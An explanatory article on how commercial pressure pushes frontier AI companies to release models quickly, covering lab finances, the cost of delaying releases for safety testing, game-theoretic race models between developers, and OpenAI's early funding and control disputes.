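# Commercial pressure on AI companies to release models quickly, and its conflict with safety

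## How frontier AI companies spend and earn money

Commercial pressure here means an AI company's financial reasons to release a model sooner than it otherwise would and to keep its methods from rivals. The pressure is heaviest at the frontier labs, the few companies that develop frontier models, meaning models at or near the highest general capability available at the time. The best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Google DeepMind. Before releasing a model, these companies test it for dangerous abilities, such as skill at breaking into computer systems, and for faults in its behavior. Testing takes time, during which a finished and very expensive product brings in no money. Whether labs have cut safety work short for that reason is disputed, and following the dispute requires some knowledge of how a lab spends and earns money.

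### Costs before and after release

A frontier lab's main cost is compute, the computing capacity it uses to develop and run its models. Before a model earns anything, the lab spends money on research and development (R&D), which includes experiments, even failed ones, the training runs in which the model learns from data, and research staff pay. Once the model is on sale, the lab also pays for inference, which means running the model to answer users. Inference cost rises with use because each answer takes up chip time, while R&D cost stays the same however many people use the model.

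Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI industry trends, has broken down the spending of Anthropic and two smaller developers in China, MiniMax and Z.ai. The figures for the Chinese companies come from the documents both published when they went public. The Anthropic figures are based on press reports from the end of 2025, and Epoch calls them somewhat speculative.

| Millions of dollars | Revenue | R&D compute | Inference compute | Staff and other |
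|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | 4,500 | 4,100 | 2,700 | 2,900 |
| MiniMax, January–September 2025 | 53 | 142 | 38 | 134 |
| Z.ai, January–June 2025 | 27 | 183 | 9 | 120 |

All three companies spent more on compute for developing models than for serving customers, with Z.ai spending about twenty times as much. They spent most of that development money before the resulting models had any customers. Data centers also require most of their spending up front. A typical one-gigawatt AI data center costs $38 billion to build and equip but only $0.9 billion a year to operate, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, so its builder has good reason to want a tenant on a long contract.

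A model's R&D cost is less clear-cut than the definition suggests. Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026) point out in *Can AI companies become profitable?*, an Epoch AI analysis, that a model draws on research done for its predecessors and on failed experiments, and that any rule for dividing these costs among models is partly arbitrary. Whether a model "made money" therefore depends a good deal on which research its maker counts toward its cost.

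### Gross margin

Gross margin is the share of revenue left after paying the direct cost of serving users, which for an AI lab is mostly inference. An article in the newsletter Understanding AI gives the example of a coffee shop that sells a $4 coffee made from $2 of beans, for a gross margin of 50%. The article also contrasts Amazon and MoviePass, which both lost a great deal of money. Amazon might pay $7 or $8 for a CD and sell it for $9.95, and its losses came from expanding into new markets. MoviePass sold a $9.95 cinema subscription and paid theaters full price for the tickets subscribers used, which were typically worth more than $9.95, so it lost money on the typical customer.

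Frontier AI companies have lower gross margins than most software companies. Sevilla and colleagues cite a margin of about 33% for OpenAI in 2025 and a projected 40% for Anthropic, compared with the 60 to 80% that is usual for software. One reason is that answering free users costs as much as answering paying ones, and by the same analysis, free users accounted for 40 to 50% of OpenAI's inference compute in 2025. A lab with a positive gross margin can still be far from profitable, because it also has to pay for salaries, marketing and, above all, R&D.

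### Why a lab can lose money on profitable models

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in August 2025 that the labs' losses look worse than they are. He was speaking on *Cheeky Pint*, a podcast hosted by John Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe. Amodei gave the example of a lab that trains one model a year. Each model costs ten times as much as the last, goes on sale the year after its training, and brings in twice what it cost.

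| Year | Revenue from last year's model | Cost of training the next model | Company's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | none | $100 million | −$100 million |
| 2024 | $200 million | $1 billion | −$800 million |
| 2025 | $2 billion | $10 billion | −$8 billion |

Amodei argued that each model would be profitable if it were a separate company, even though the company as a whole loses money each year. The model that cost $100 million in 2023 brought in $200 million in 2024, and the one that cost $1 billion brought in $2 billion. The losses come from training a new and much larger model every year. They end when models can grow no further, which leaves a large and profitable business, or when models stop improving, in which case the lab writes off the cost of a final, very expensive training run.

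Amodei called this example a cartoon, and it assumes that inference costs are low enough for the model to make a profit. With a gross margin of 40%, the $200 million of revenue would leave $80 million, less than the $100 million the model cost. A model that brings in twice its R&D cost makes a profit only if its gross margin is above 50%. Collison suggested that models earn back their cost in nine to twelve months, but Amodei declined to make any specific claim.

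In an early 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Amodei gave a version that includes inference costs. A model costs $1 billion to train and $1 billion to run, and brings in $4 billion, so it makes a $2 billion profit while the company spends $10 billion on the next one. This version is more robust, since the model would earn back its training cost even at a 40% margin after inference. But it also assumes twice as much revenue per dollar of training as the earlier version, and Amodei described these numbers as stylized too.

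Patel objected that a lab cannot really treat the next model as a separate venture, because training it is part of what keeps customers. He said a lab that stopped would enjoy its profits for perhaps two months before losing them to a rival with a better model. Amodei agreed that this describes the present, but replied that training costs must level off eventually because the economy can only supply so much. Both can be right. The per-model accounts suggest that the industry could be profitable if every lab stopped scaling up, but they don't show how any single lab could stop first.

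Suppose a model brings in *k* times its R&D cost after subtracting inference costs, and the next model costs *g* times as much to develop. Ignoring other expenses, the company loses money in every year in which *g* is larger than *k*. In the two versions of Amodei's example, *k* is 2 in one and 3 in the other, and *g* is 10 in both.

A *g* of 10 is higher than the growth recorded so far. Epoch's estimates of the cost of the most expensive single training run, charted in Dror Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, have risen about tenfold since OpenAI's GPT-4 in 2023, or roughly doubled each year. Single runs are only part of what labs spend on compute. Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, published by Epoch in November 2026, calculates that total compute spending has grown about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Anthropic spent almost $10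 billion on compute and related infrastructure between July and September 2026, against $433 million in the whole of 2023. Those totals include inference, so they are not a clean measure of *g*, but growth of three or four times a year would be enough to keep a lab with a *k* of 2 unprofitable.

Revenue has also grown very quickly. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion by August, according to Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* (2026). Anthropic still made an operating loss in the third quarter, on revenue of $17 billion, according to Nolan's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026).

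### Buying compute before the customers arrive

Labs have to order compute well before they know how much of it customers will want. Amodei gave Patel a hypothetical example in which a lab spends $100 billion a year on compute, half for training and half for inference. The inference supports $150 billion of revenue, so the lab makes a $50 billion profit. If demand is lower than expected and revenue is only $90 billion, the lab still has to pay for the compute and loses $10 billion, though it has more spare capacity for research. If demand is higher, profits rise but less compute is left for research. Amodei said that a lab that bought compute for very fast growth and was wrong by a single year could go bankrupt.

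Labs have placed such orders for far more than they were earning at the time. In November 2025, when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion, Anthropic announced plans to invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* traces nearly $50 billion of debt connected with the buildout. Much of it was arranged before Anthropic's revenue jumped in 2026, so lenders were counting on models that did not yet exist.

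### The payback condition

Model lifetime is the time during which a model is its company's leading product, before a successor replaces it. With that term the condition for a model to earn back its cost is short. Let *D* be the R&D cost, *n* the lifetime in months, *R* the revenue in a given month and *m* the gross margin in that month. The model pays for itself if

m₁R₁ + m₂R₂ + … + mₙRₙ > D

A model makes a profit only if its gross margin times its revenue, summed over its lifetime, exceeds its R&D cost *D*. If the margin *m* and monthly revenue *R* are steady, its lifetime in months, *n*, must satisfy *n* > *D* / (*mR*). A model that cost $3 billion to develop and brings in $1 billion a month at a 50% margin must therefore stay at the frontier for more than six months.

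By the time of release, *D* is already spent, so the lab can change only the other terms. It has limited control over *m*, because customers will not pay much more than the next-best model is worth to them. Amodei still expects margins to stay well above zero. Entry costs are so high that only three or four firms may remain, as in cloud computing. Economists would expect prices to settle above cost with so few firms (Amodei named the Cournot equilibrium, the textbook model of a few firms that each choose how much to produce). The models also have different strengths, so each lab has some customers who would rather not switch.

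The lifetime *n* depends largely on rivals. Sevilla and colleagues compare frontier models to "rapidly-depreciating infrastructure", whose value the owner must extract before a competitor or a successor makes it obsolete. They add that a model that doesn't meet the payback condition can still be a sensible investment, because it attracts customers and funding and much of the research carries over to the next model.

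### What a month's delay costs

In a hypothetical example of how this affects safety testing, a lab has spent $5.5 billion on R&D and has a new model ready on January 1. Its current model earns $400 million a month in gross profit (revenue minus inference costs), and the new one would earn $1 billion a month. A rival will release a better model on July 1, and from then on the lab's income will be the same no matter when it released its new model.

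Suppose a lab's new model costs $5.5 billion and earns $1 billion a month until a rival overtakes it on July 1. If the lab releases the model on January 1, it leads for six months and earns $6 billion, a profit of $500 million. If the lab spends January on further safety tests, the model leads for five months and earns $5 billion, a loss of $500 million. The lab can't recover the lost month later, because the rival's release date stays the same.

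The delay reduces the new model's gross profit by $1 billion, but the company as a whole loses only $600 million. The old model stays on sale during January and earns $400 million that it would not have earned if its customers had moved to the new model on January 1. A delay of *d* months therefore costs the company *d* times the difference between the two models' monthly gross profits.

This difference depends on a lab's position. If a competitor has already drawn customers away and the old model earns only $100 million a month, the same delay costs $900 million, so a lab that has fallen behind loses more by waiting than one whose current model still leads. The cost would be higher if customers left during the wait and never returned, and lower if the lab lacked the compute to serve all the new demand. If the rival also took an extra month, the new model would have its full six months from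 February to July, and most of the lost revenue would only be postponed.

The lab can compare the $600 million cost of the delay with the money that testing might save it. The two would be equal if testing had a one-in-ten chance of catching a fault that would cost the company $6 billion in lawsuits, repairs and lost customers. This calculation leaves out harm to people who are not customers and are unlikely to sue, unless managers choose to include it or the law makes them.

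### Four sources of pressure

The accounts above give a lab four separate reasons to hurry:

- Lifetimes are short, and GPT-5, which OpenAI replaced after four months, probably did not earn back its R&D cost in that time by Sevilla and colleagues' estimate.
- Investors who paid for growth expect to see it, and those who buy shares on the public market will want rising earnings and wider margins, according to Axios' *Don't get used to cheap AI* (2026).
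- Compute bills are largely fixed while income can fall, a mismatch that Anthropic acknowledged in its share-offering documents, where it described much of its revenue as free of long-term contracts, as Rubio-Licht (2026), in *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem*, reported.
- Every lab fears being overtaken, because one that went on selling its current models and never trained another would, as Amodei told Patel, fall behind and lose its demand.

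## 2013–2019: Early models of a race between AI developers

Before AI companies had much of a market to lose, theorists were studying the fear of being overtaken by a rival. In October 2013 the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University published *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a mathematical model of several teams racing to build the first AI. The paper is about a single, very powerful machine rather than a series of products, and its model has no prices, customers or revenue. Its teams still face much the same choice as a frontier lab with an untested AI model, because precautions slow them down and a rival may finish first.

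### How a team trades safety for speed

Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and a maximum *µ*. Each team also chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, so the risk of disaster depends only on the winner's precautions. If *µ* is large, teams differ widely in capability, and cutting precautions seldom changes who wins. If *µ* is small, a slight cut in precautions can decide the race.

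Enmity, written *e*, measures how much a team minds losing. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 1 − *e* if another team's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. Between companies, enmity is high whenever a rival's success would take away most of a company's business, even if there is no ill will.

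Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/*µ*. Winning is worth *s* to the team and losing to an equally careful rival is worth *s*(1 − *e*), so each extra win gains it *se*. But the team would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, and in those cases it has now added ε to the chance of disaster. It stops cutting when the gain equals the loss:

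*se*/*µ* = 1/*n*, which gives *s* = *µ*/(*en*)

If *µ*/(*en*) is more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. Otherwise the probability of disaster is 1 − *µ*/(*en*), which rises with the number of teams (*n*) and their enmity (*e*). When *µ* and *e* are 1, it is 50% for two teams and 80% for five.

At this level of safety, no team gains by changing its choice alone, a situation economists call a Nash equilibrium. Armstrong and his co-authors suggest that real teams could get there gradually through a race to the bottom, each cutting its precautions a little in response to cuts by the others.

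### Why more information can raise the danger

The 2013 paper also covers teams that know only their own capability and teams that know everyone's. A team that knows only its own capability takes fewer precautions the weaker it is, because it is unlikely to win otherwise.

If all capabilities are public, the most capable team always wins, and its safety depends on its lead over the second team, Δ. To overtake a leader with safety *s*, the second team would have to be less safe by Δ, which would give it a payoff of about *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, its payoff is *s*(1 − *e*). The second team therefore gives up if *se* is no larger than Δ. This means the leader can keep its lead with a safety level of at most Δ/*e*, so it drops nearly all its precautions when a rival is close behind.

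The formulas in the paper give these probabilities of disaster when *µ* = 2:

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Ignorance is the safest condition because teams that can't tell how close the race is can't react to it. Armstrong and colleagues thought this condition described AI research in 2013 fairly well, when developers knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. Companies that publish test scores with each new model are closer to the condition in the right-hand column.

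Both patterns have exceptions. When skill matters little and enmity is low, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge. At *µ* = 0.5 and *e* = 0.5, for example, two teams run a 67% risk if they know each other's capabilities and a 78% risk if each knows only its own. Adding teams can also reduce the risk slightly. When *µ* = 4, *e* = 0.5 and each team knows only its own capability, the risk is 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five. This is because only weak teams take chances, and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are more teams.

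Armstrong and his co-authors recommended building trust between teams, sharing technology and merging projects. They also saw some use for secrecy, but warned that it could interfere with the trust that agreements need.

### Two companies deciding whether to test longer

In an example with illustrative numbers, two companies each have a finished model and can either test it for longer or release it now. Together they will earn $1 billion in gross profit, split equally if they release at the same time. If only one releases now, it earns $700 million and the other earns $300 million.

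An untested model may have a serious fault, and if that caused a scandal, both companies would lose customers and face new restrictions. The expected loss is $100 million for each company if one of them skips the tests and $150 million for each if both do. The table gives the results in millions of dollars, with company A's first.

| | B tests longer | B releases now |
|---|---|---|
| A tests longer | 500, 500 | 200, 600 |
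| A releases now | 600, 200 | 350, 350 |

Whatever Company B does, Company A earns more by releasing now: 600 instead of 500 if B tests, and 350 instead of 200 if B releases. The same is true for B, so both release and each earns 350, although each would have earned 500 if both had tested. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Now suppose that faults are more damaging, so each company's expected loss is $250 million after one untested release and $350 million after two.

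| | B tests longer | B releases now |
|---|---|---|
| A tests longer | 500, 500 | 50, 450 |
| A releases now | 450, 50 | 150, 150 |

If B tests, A now prefers to test too, since 500 is more than 450. If B releases, A still prefers to release, since 150 is more than 50. Each company is therefore willing to test if it is confident that the other will.

The difference depends on how the expected losses compare with the value of moving first, which is $200 million in both tables. If its rival waits to test, a company does better to release now when one untested release would cost it less than $200 million. If its rival has already released, the company does better to release now when a second untested release would add less than $200 million to its losses. In the second table, one release costs $250 million and another adds only $100 million, so each company does best by doing what the other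 does. If both figures were above $200 million, testing would be the better choice whatever the rival did.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, derive the same division from a model in which two firms advance a technology until they choose to stop. When the risk is low compared with the profit from going further, a firm continues whatever its rival does. When the risk is high, it prefers to stop if and only if its rival stops too. Fudenberg and Koh quote Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who expressed the preference in the second table when he said in January 2026 that he thought he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would join it.

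The results also depend on who suffers from a disaster. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a disaster leaves every team with nothing. In *To regulate or not* (2019), another early race model, careless developers work faster and save the cost of precautions, but they alone bear the risk of disaster. This gives each developer a reason to be careful even if its rivals are not.

### Liability, regulation and customers

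In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all affiliated with OpenAI, examined what could make companies bear more of the cost of their own faults. They pointed out that customers who can see how safe a product is will pay less for an unsafe one. Liability law makes companies pay for the harm they do, and regulators can fine them or forbid a release. In the first table above, a penalty of more than $150 million for each untested release would make testing the better choice whatever the rival did. In the second table, a penalty of more than $100 million would be enough.

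Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, but they don't generally race to the bottom on safety. Askell and her co-authors think this is most likely because regulation, lawsuits and customers make failures expensive for them.

They expected these incentives to be weaker for AI. Customers can't judge the safety of a complex model, and its developer may misjudge it too. Much of the harm falls on people who never bought the product, such as a defendant whom a court's biased software rates as dangerous. A company can't pay out more than it has, so liability gives it too little reason to avoid the very worst outcomes. Regulators would need detailed technical knowledge, and a company that dislikes one country's rules can often move to another.

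Where these incentives fall short, companies may still be able to cooperate. The paper gives a condition for when they will. Let *p* be the probability that company A assigns to B's testing. A should test if

*p* × (both test) + (1 − *p*) × (only A tests) > *p* × (only A releases) + (1 − *p*) × (both release)

where each bracket stands for A's payoff in that outcome. With the numbers in the second table, A should test only if *p* is above two-thirds. In the first table no value of *p* is high enough.

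Askell and colleagues draw from this condition five factors that make cooperation more likely: greater trust (a higher *p*), a larger payoff when both companies cooperate, a smaller loss for a company that cooperates alone, a smaller gain for a company that exploits the other's cooperation, and a worse outcome when neither cooperates. For example, if loyal customers raised the lone tester's payoff in the second table from 50 to 100, A would need a *p* of only one-half.

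Cooperating on safety in this sense leaves companies free to compete on everything else. It is also easier when the same companies deal with each other repeatedly, because each can reward or punish what the others did last time. The paper cites the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects American nuclear plants, as an example of an industry policing itself. Observers generally rate it above the chemical industry's equivalent, Responsible Care, possibly because it is backed by a government regulator that can impose penalties. AI developers have voluntarily adopted some common safety measures, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found limited evidence on how well these work in the long term.

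### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

OpenAI had already made a promise of this kind in its 2018 Charter. It was concerned about a race in the late stages of developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental work. If a safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI wrote, "we commit to stop competing with and start assisting this project". A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

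In the 2013 model, such a promise could help because, when all capabilities are public, the leader's safety depends on its lead over the next team. If a close rival withdraws, the leader has room for more precautions. But OpenAI left the details to case-by-case agreements and didn't specify who would judge whether another project qualified. The clause also applied only near the end of a race to AGI, not to ordinary product releases.

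It is unclear whether the promise still holds. A table in the *November update* from the campaign group Not For Private Gain lists it as surviving OpenAI's corporate restructuring, along with the rest of the Charter. OpenAI's newer statement of principles, published in April 2026, leaves it out, according to Index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version*.

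### When safety pays

In the 2013 model, precautions benefit a team only by lowering the chance of disaster if it wins. For companies, they can also bring commercial benefits, because an AI system that makes fewer mistakes is cheaper to use and easier to sell. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, includes these benefits in a model of one AI developer and several competing firms that use its product. In one example, the firms are travel agencies whose chatbot might give customers unqualified legal advice. Each accident costs the agency money, and extra safety training makes accidents rarer, though with diminishing returns.

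Competition between the agencies generally leads them to spend more on safety than would maximize their combined profit, because an agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can win business at the others' expense. But the AI developer may spend too little, because it has to bargain over its fees and doesn't receive the full value of the safety it provides.

These results weaken the claim that competition always works against safety, but they apply only to some faults. Tsoy explicitly excludes catastrophic risks and considers common errors that training can reduce. Safety spending in his model also doesn't delay a release. A lab may therefore have good commercial reasons to stop its chatbot from insulting customers but little reason to spend another month testing for a rare and disastrous failure.

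### When the winner doesn't take everything

In the 2013 model, the race ends with a single winner, whereas frontier labs have so far taken turns in the lead, often for only a few months. Askell and her co-authors anticipated that AI development might turn out to be a perpetual race to stay ahead. They also warned that coming first might be worth little, since later entrants can learn from the leader's research and mistakes. That would weaken their own argument that competition could lead to a race to the bottom on safety.

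In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) examines how much the prize for speed matters. He models labs going through a "takeoff period", from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Arriving early improves a lab's odds of winning a commercial prize but doesn't guarantee it. In the main case, a lab that is a year ahead of two rivals who are level with each other wins 55% of the time.

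Labs that followed a common rule would accept another month of delay if it reduced their cumulative hazard (roughly, the monthly risks of catastrophe added together) by at least *r*, the monthly rate at which they discount future income. A lab in a race demands a reduction of

*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*

where *N* is the number of labs, *κ* measures how much an early arrival improves the odds, and *π* is the prize's share of the industry's total value. The discount rate is multiplied by *N* because each lab counts only its own share of the danger it adds. The other term is the value of taking the prize from rivals. With three labs, *r* = 0.25%, *κ* = 0.075 and *π* = 0.5, the racing lab's threshold is about 8.3%, or 33 times the threshold under a common rule.

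| | Takeoff period, months | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Four or five racing labs | 14.6 | 81% |
| Three racing labs | 18 | 75% |
| Two racing labs | 27.7 | 53% |
| Three labs, early arrival counts half as much | 29.4 | 49% |
| Three labs, early arrival doesn't count | 55 | 12% |
| Common rule for all labs | 69 | 6% |

The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose *κ* so that racing labs would spend half their compute on research, so these figures are not forecasts. The comparison between rows is more informative. Racing is much slower when speed counts for less, so the early models' result depends heavily on the actual size of the reward for coming first. Gan's model also omits income from customers during the race, which a real company loses for each month it delays a release.

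*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) keeps a large prize for coming first but gives each firm a limited budget to divide between speed and safety. Risk again rises with the number of firms, because each puts a larger share of its budget into speed. Below a certain number of firms, larger budgets reduce the risk, since each firm can put more into both speed and safety. Above that number, firms race even though they expect building AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explained in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well compete and hope to win. Anthropic makes a related collective-action argument about its own safety policy.

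The models differ on what happens if one company slows down alone. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors find that a believable commitment to go slower leads rivals to slow down too. In Gan's model, rivals' response to a small slowdown depends on the size of the prize. With three labs, rivals slow down if the prize is worth more than three times what each lab would be worth without it, and speed up if it is worth less. Either way, one lab slowing down alone achieves much less than a common rule.

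### A race that continues

In a second paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh drop the final prize. Two firms earn profits continuously and can change speed at any time, while safety research advances at a steady pace. Disaster becomes possible only when the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, and a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

A firm's profit grows at rate *α* with its own capability and shrinks at rate *β* with its rival's, and safety research moves at a fraction *g* of the firms' top speed. The outcome depends on the effective hazard, a single number that summarizes how dangerous racing is:

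- Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), both firms race, and they can't sustain a slower pace.
- Between that value and (1 − *g*)*α*, the firms may either race or keep pace with safety research, depending on what each expects of the other.
- Above (1 − *g*)*α*, keeping pace is an equilibrium and unconditional racing is not.

With *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. The lower boundary reflects *α* − *β*, which is what the firms give up by slowing down together. The upper boundary reflects *α*, which is what a firm gives up by slowing down alone. The range between them is the continuous version of the second payoff table.

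Firms that meet repeatedly can use information about each other's progress to check on each other and respond, whereas the teams in Armstrong's 2013 model choose their precautions once and can use the knowledge that a race is close only to decide how much to cut. If a rival sees a firm's progress only when the firm releases a model, a firm that secretly speeds up can build a lasting lead before the rival reacts. In the middle range, a long enough delay makes restraint impossible to sustain.

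But openness doesn't always help. In *Racing to Ruin*, where stopping is permanent, Fudenberg and Koh add the possibility that a rival will never stop. With faster detection, each firm then loses less by waiting for the other to stop first. When trust is moderate, a small improvement in transparency can prevent an early stop that would otherwise have happened, and only a larger improvement restores it. Gan examines complete openness, with every lab publishing its capability findings at once. No lab can then get ahead, and all of them slow to the pace a common rule would set. He notes that real publication comes late, leaves things out and also reaches foreign competitors.

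All of these models assume that companies calculate correctly. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested how people behave in a simplified two-player race. Players responded to what their opponent had done in earlier rounds, and those who had fallen behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. The players were volunteers, not executives answerable to a board, but their behavior is consistent with commercial incentives, because a delay harms a lab more once it has lost customers to a competitor.

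## 2015–2019: Why OpenAI took on investors

OpenAI's founders thought they were behind before they had hired anyone. In May 2015 Sam Altman, then head of the startup incubator Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX. Altman doubted anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, so he thought it would be good "for someone other than Google to do it first". Google already owned DeepMind. Altman proposed a nonprofit that would hold the technology for the world's benefit. In June he added that researchers should get shares in Y Combinator's startups, so their wealth would not depend on what they built. The exchange is in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, which collects messages from Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI and from OpenAI's blog posts.

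### The founding promises

The founders registered OpenAI as a nonprofit on December 8, 2015. Under its articles of incorporation, it was "not organized for the private gain of any person"; *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman* (Field) lists the articles among the trial exhibits. Three days later, *Introducing OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2015) announced that OpenAI would work "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", encourage its researchers to publish, and share any patents. But a few weeks later its research director, Ilya Sutskever, told Musk that it should share less science as AGI came closer. The original announcement, reproduced in *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015), promised to spread AI as broadly and evenly "as is possible safely". OpenAI's current copy of the page has only "as possible".

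OpenAI also announced that its backers had committed $1 billion. Altman and Greg Brockman, the chief technology officer, had planned to raise $100 million. Musk told Brockman in November 2015 that they needed a much bigger number to avoid "sounding hopeless" next to Google and Facebook, and promised to cover whatever other donors didn't. The nonprofit raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from everyone else, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI and Elon Musk* (2024). Musk testified that he gave roughly $38 million, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). On either figure, donors gave about a seventh of the announced sum.

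Pay was the first cost to rise. On launch day Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make counteroffers to the whole team, and the next day OpenAI raised each founding employee's salary from $175,000 to $275,000. In February 2016 Brockman sent Musk a list of rivals' offers, including about $1.25 million a year from Facebook's AI lab to one of OpenAI's founding researchers, and Musk told him to offer more.

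### From donated computers to a $10 billion estimate

For its first two years, OpenAI could hope to get compute cheaply. In September 2016, Microsoft offered it $60 million worth of compute for $10 million, on condition that OpenAI try Microsoft's software and promote it to other developers. Musk wrote that the terms made him nauseous. Microsoft dropped the requirement to promote its software and agreed to a $50 million deal that either side could end at any time.

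In 2017 OpenAI was training a program to play the video game Dota 2, and found that it learned better with more computers. On June 12 Sutskever wrote to Musk that the smallest cluster a lab needed to compete had become 10 to 100 times larger. On July 12 he sent a longer memo, "The business of building AGI", in which he wanted to go from 600 GPUs, the chips used for training, to 5,000 as soon as possible. They would cost up to $12 million to buy and $5–6 million to run for a year. That alone would have taken more than half of the $33 million in revenue on OpenAI's 2017 tax return, an exhibit in a later version of Field's list, *Evidence exhibits elon musk sam altman openai trial*. Spending would then have to grow exponentially, although Sutskever thought that less than $10 billion of hardware would ultimately be enough to build AGI.

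He also wrote in the memo that to stay ahead of its competitors, OpenAI needed the best results in the field each year and "an overwhelming hardware advantage". He was wrong to expect robotics to be "completely solved" within three years, and the $10 billion figure was probably too low, given that Anthropic now spends almost that much in a quarter. But he was right that the cost would soon far exceed what OpenAI's donors had given.

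### The fight over control

By the summer of 2017 Musk, Brockman and Sutskever all favored some kind of for-profit company. In December 2016 Musk had told colleagues at Neuralink, another of his companies, that the nonprofit form might have been a mistake because "sense of urgency is not as high". On July 13, 2017, Brockman told Shivon Zilis, Musk's go-between with OpenAI, that Musk thought a nonprofit had been right early on but might no longer be. Brockman and Sutskever agreed. On August 11, after OpenAI's program beat top players at one-on-one Dota, Musk told the others that it was time for the next step.

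The founders then spent six weeks negotiating over who would run the new company. Zilis summarized Brockman and Sutskever's position for Musk on August 28. They wanted to raise between $200 million and $1 billion initially, and could accept Musk having a great deal of control for two or three years. But they insisted that no one person should have absolute control of AGI if OpenAI built it. Musk replied that this was "very annoying" and that they should start a company. Around the same time, Jared Birchall, who manages Musk's money, held back the usual quarterly donation of $5 million, and Musk told him to keep holding it. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, covered salaries and running costs in the meantime.

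In September Brockman and Sutskever proposed giving Musk 51.20% of the shares and themselves and Altman 11.01% each. On September 13 Musk wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly". He wanted to appoint four directors and have the other founders appoint three, and he expected his share of the votes to fall to a quarter once the board had sixteen members. Two days later Birchall registered a public benefit corporation on Musk's instructions. This type of for-profit company, which the founders called a "B-corp", requires its directors to weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests.

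On September 20 Brockman and Sutskever backed out. They wrote to Musk that his terms left him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", whatever he intended now. They also told Altman that they didn't understand why he wanted so much to be chief executive, since his reasons kept changing. Musk replied nine minutes later that he would stop funding OpenAI until they made a firm commitment to stay, because otherwise he was "providing free funding for you to create a startup". Altman wrote that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit. Two days later Zilis told Musk that Brockman and Sutskever wanted to continue with it as well.

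In these emails, the founders treated Google much as a high-enmity team treats its rivals in the 2013 race model. Brockman and Sutskever shared Musk's fear that DeepMind's Demis Hassabis "could create an AGI dictatorship". They refused Musk's terms because they thought those terms carried a similar danger.

### The Tesla proposal and Musk's departure

OpenAI still had no source of billions of dollars. In January 2018 the founders considered trying to raise $10 billion through an initial coin offering, a sale of digital tokens to the public. Members of the safety team objected, and Musk at first agreed to the plan but later decided it would destroy OpenAI's credibility.

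On January 31 Musk told the other founders that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". That evening Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI whom Musk had hired away to Tesla, wrote to him that DeepMind had spent about $250 million in 2016, not counting compute, and might now be spending half a billion a year. Google's parent company, with about $20 billion in annual profit, could easily afford it. OpenAI, Karpathy wrote, was "burning cash", and by publishing its research it might be helping Google for free. He thought a for-profit OpenAI could attract investment, but that developing a product would take attention away from research, and that investors "might exert too much pressure in the wrong directions".

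His preferred solution was for OpenAI to "attach to Tesla as its cash cow". OpenAI would help Tesla finish its self-driving software, and the extra car sales would pay for AI research. Musk forwarded the memo to Brockman and Sutskever as "exactly right". But a merger would also have made OpenAI answerable to shareholders, in this case those of a public car company. Brockman and Sutskever had already pointed out in September that Tesla's duty to maximize shareholder returns was "not aligned with OpenAI's mission".

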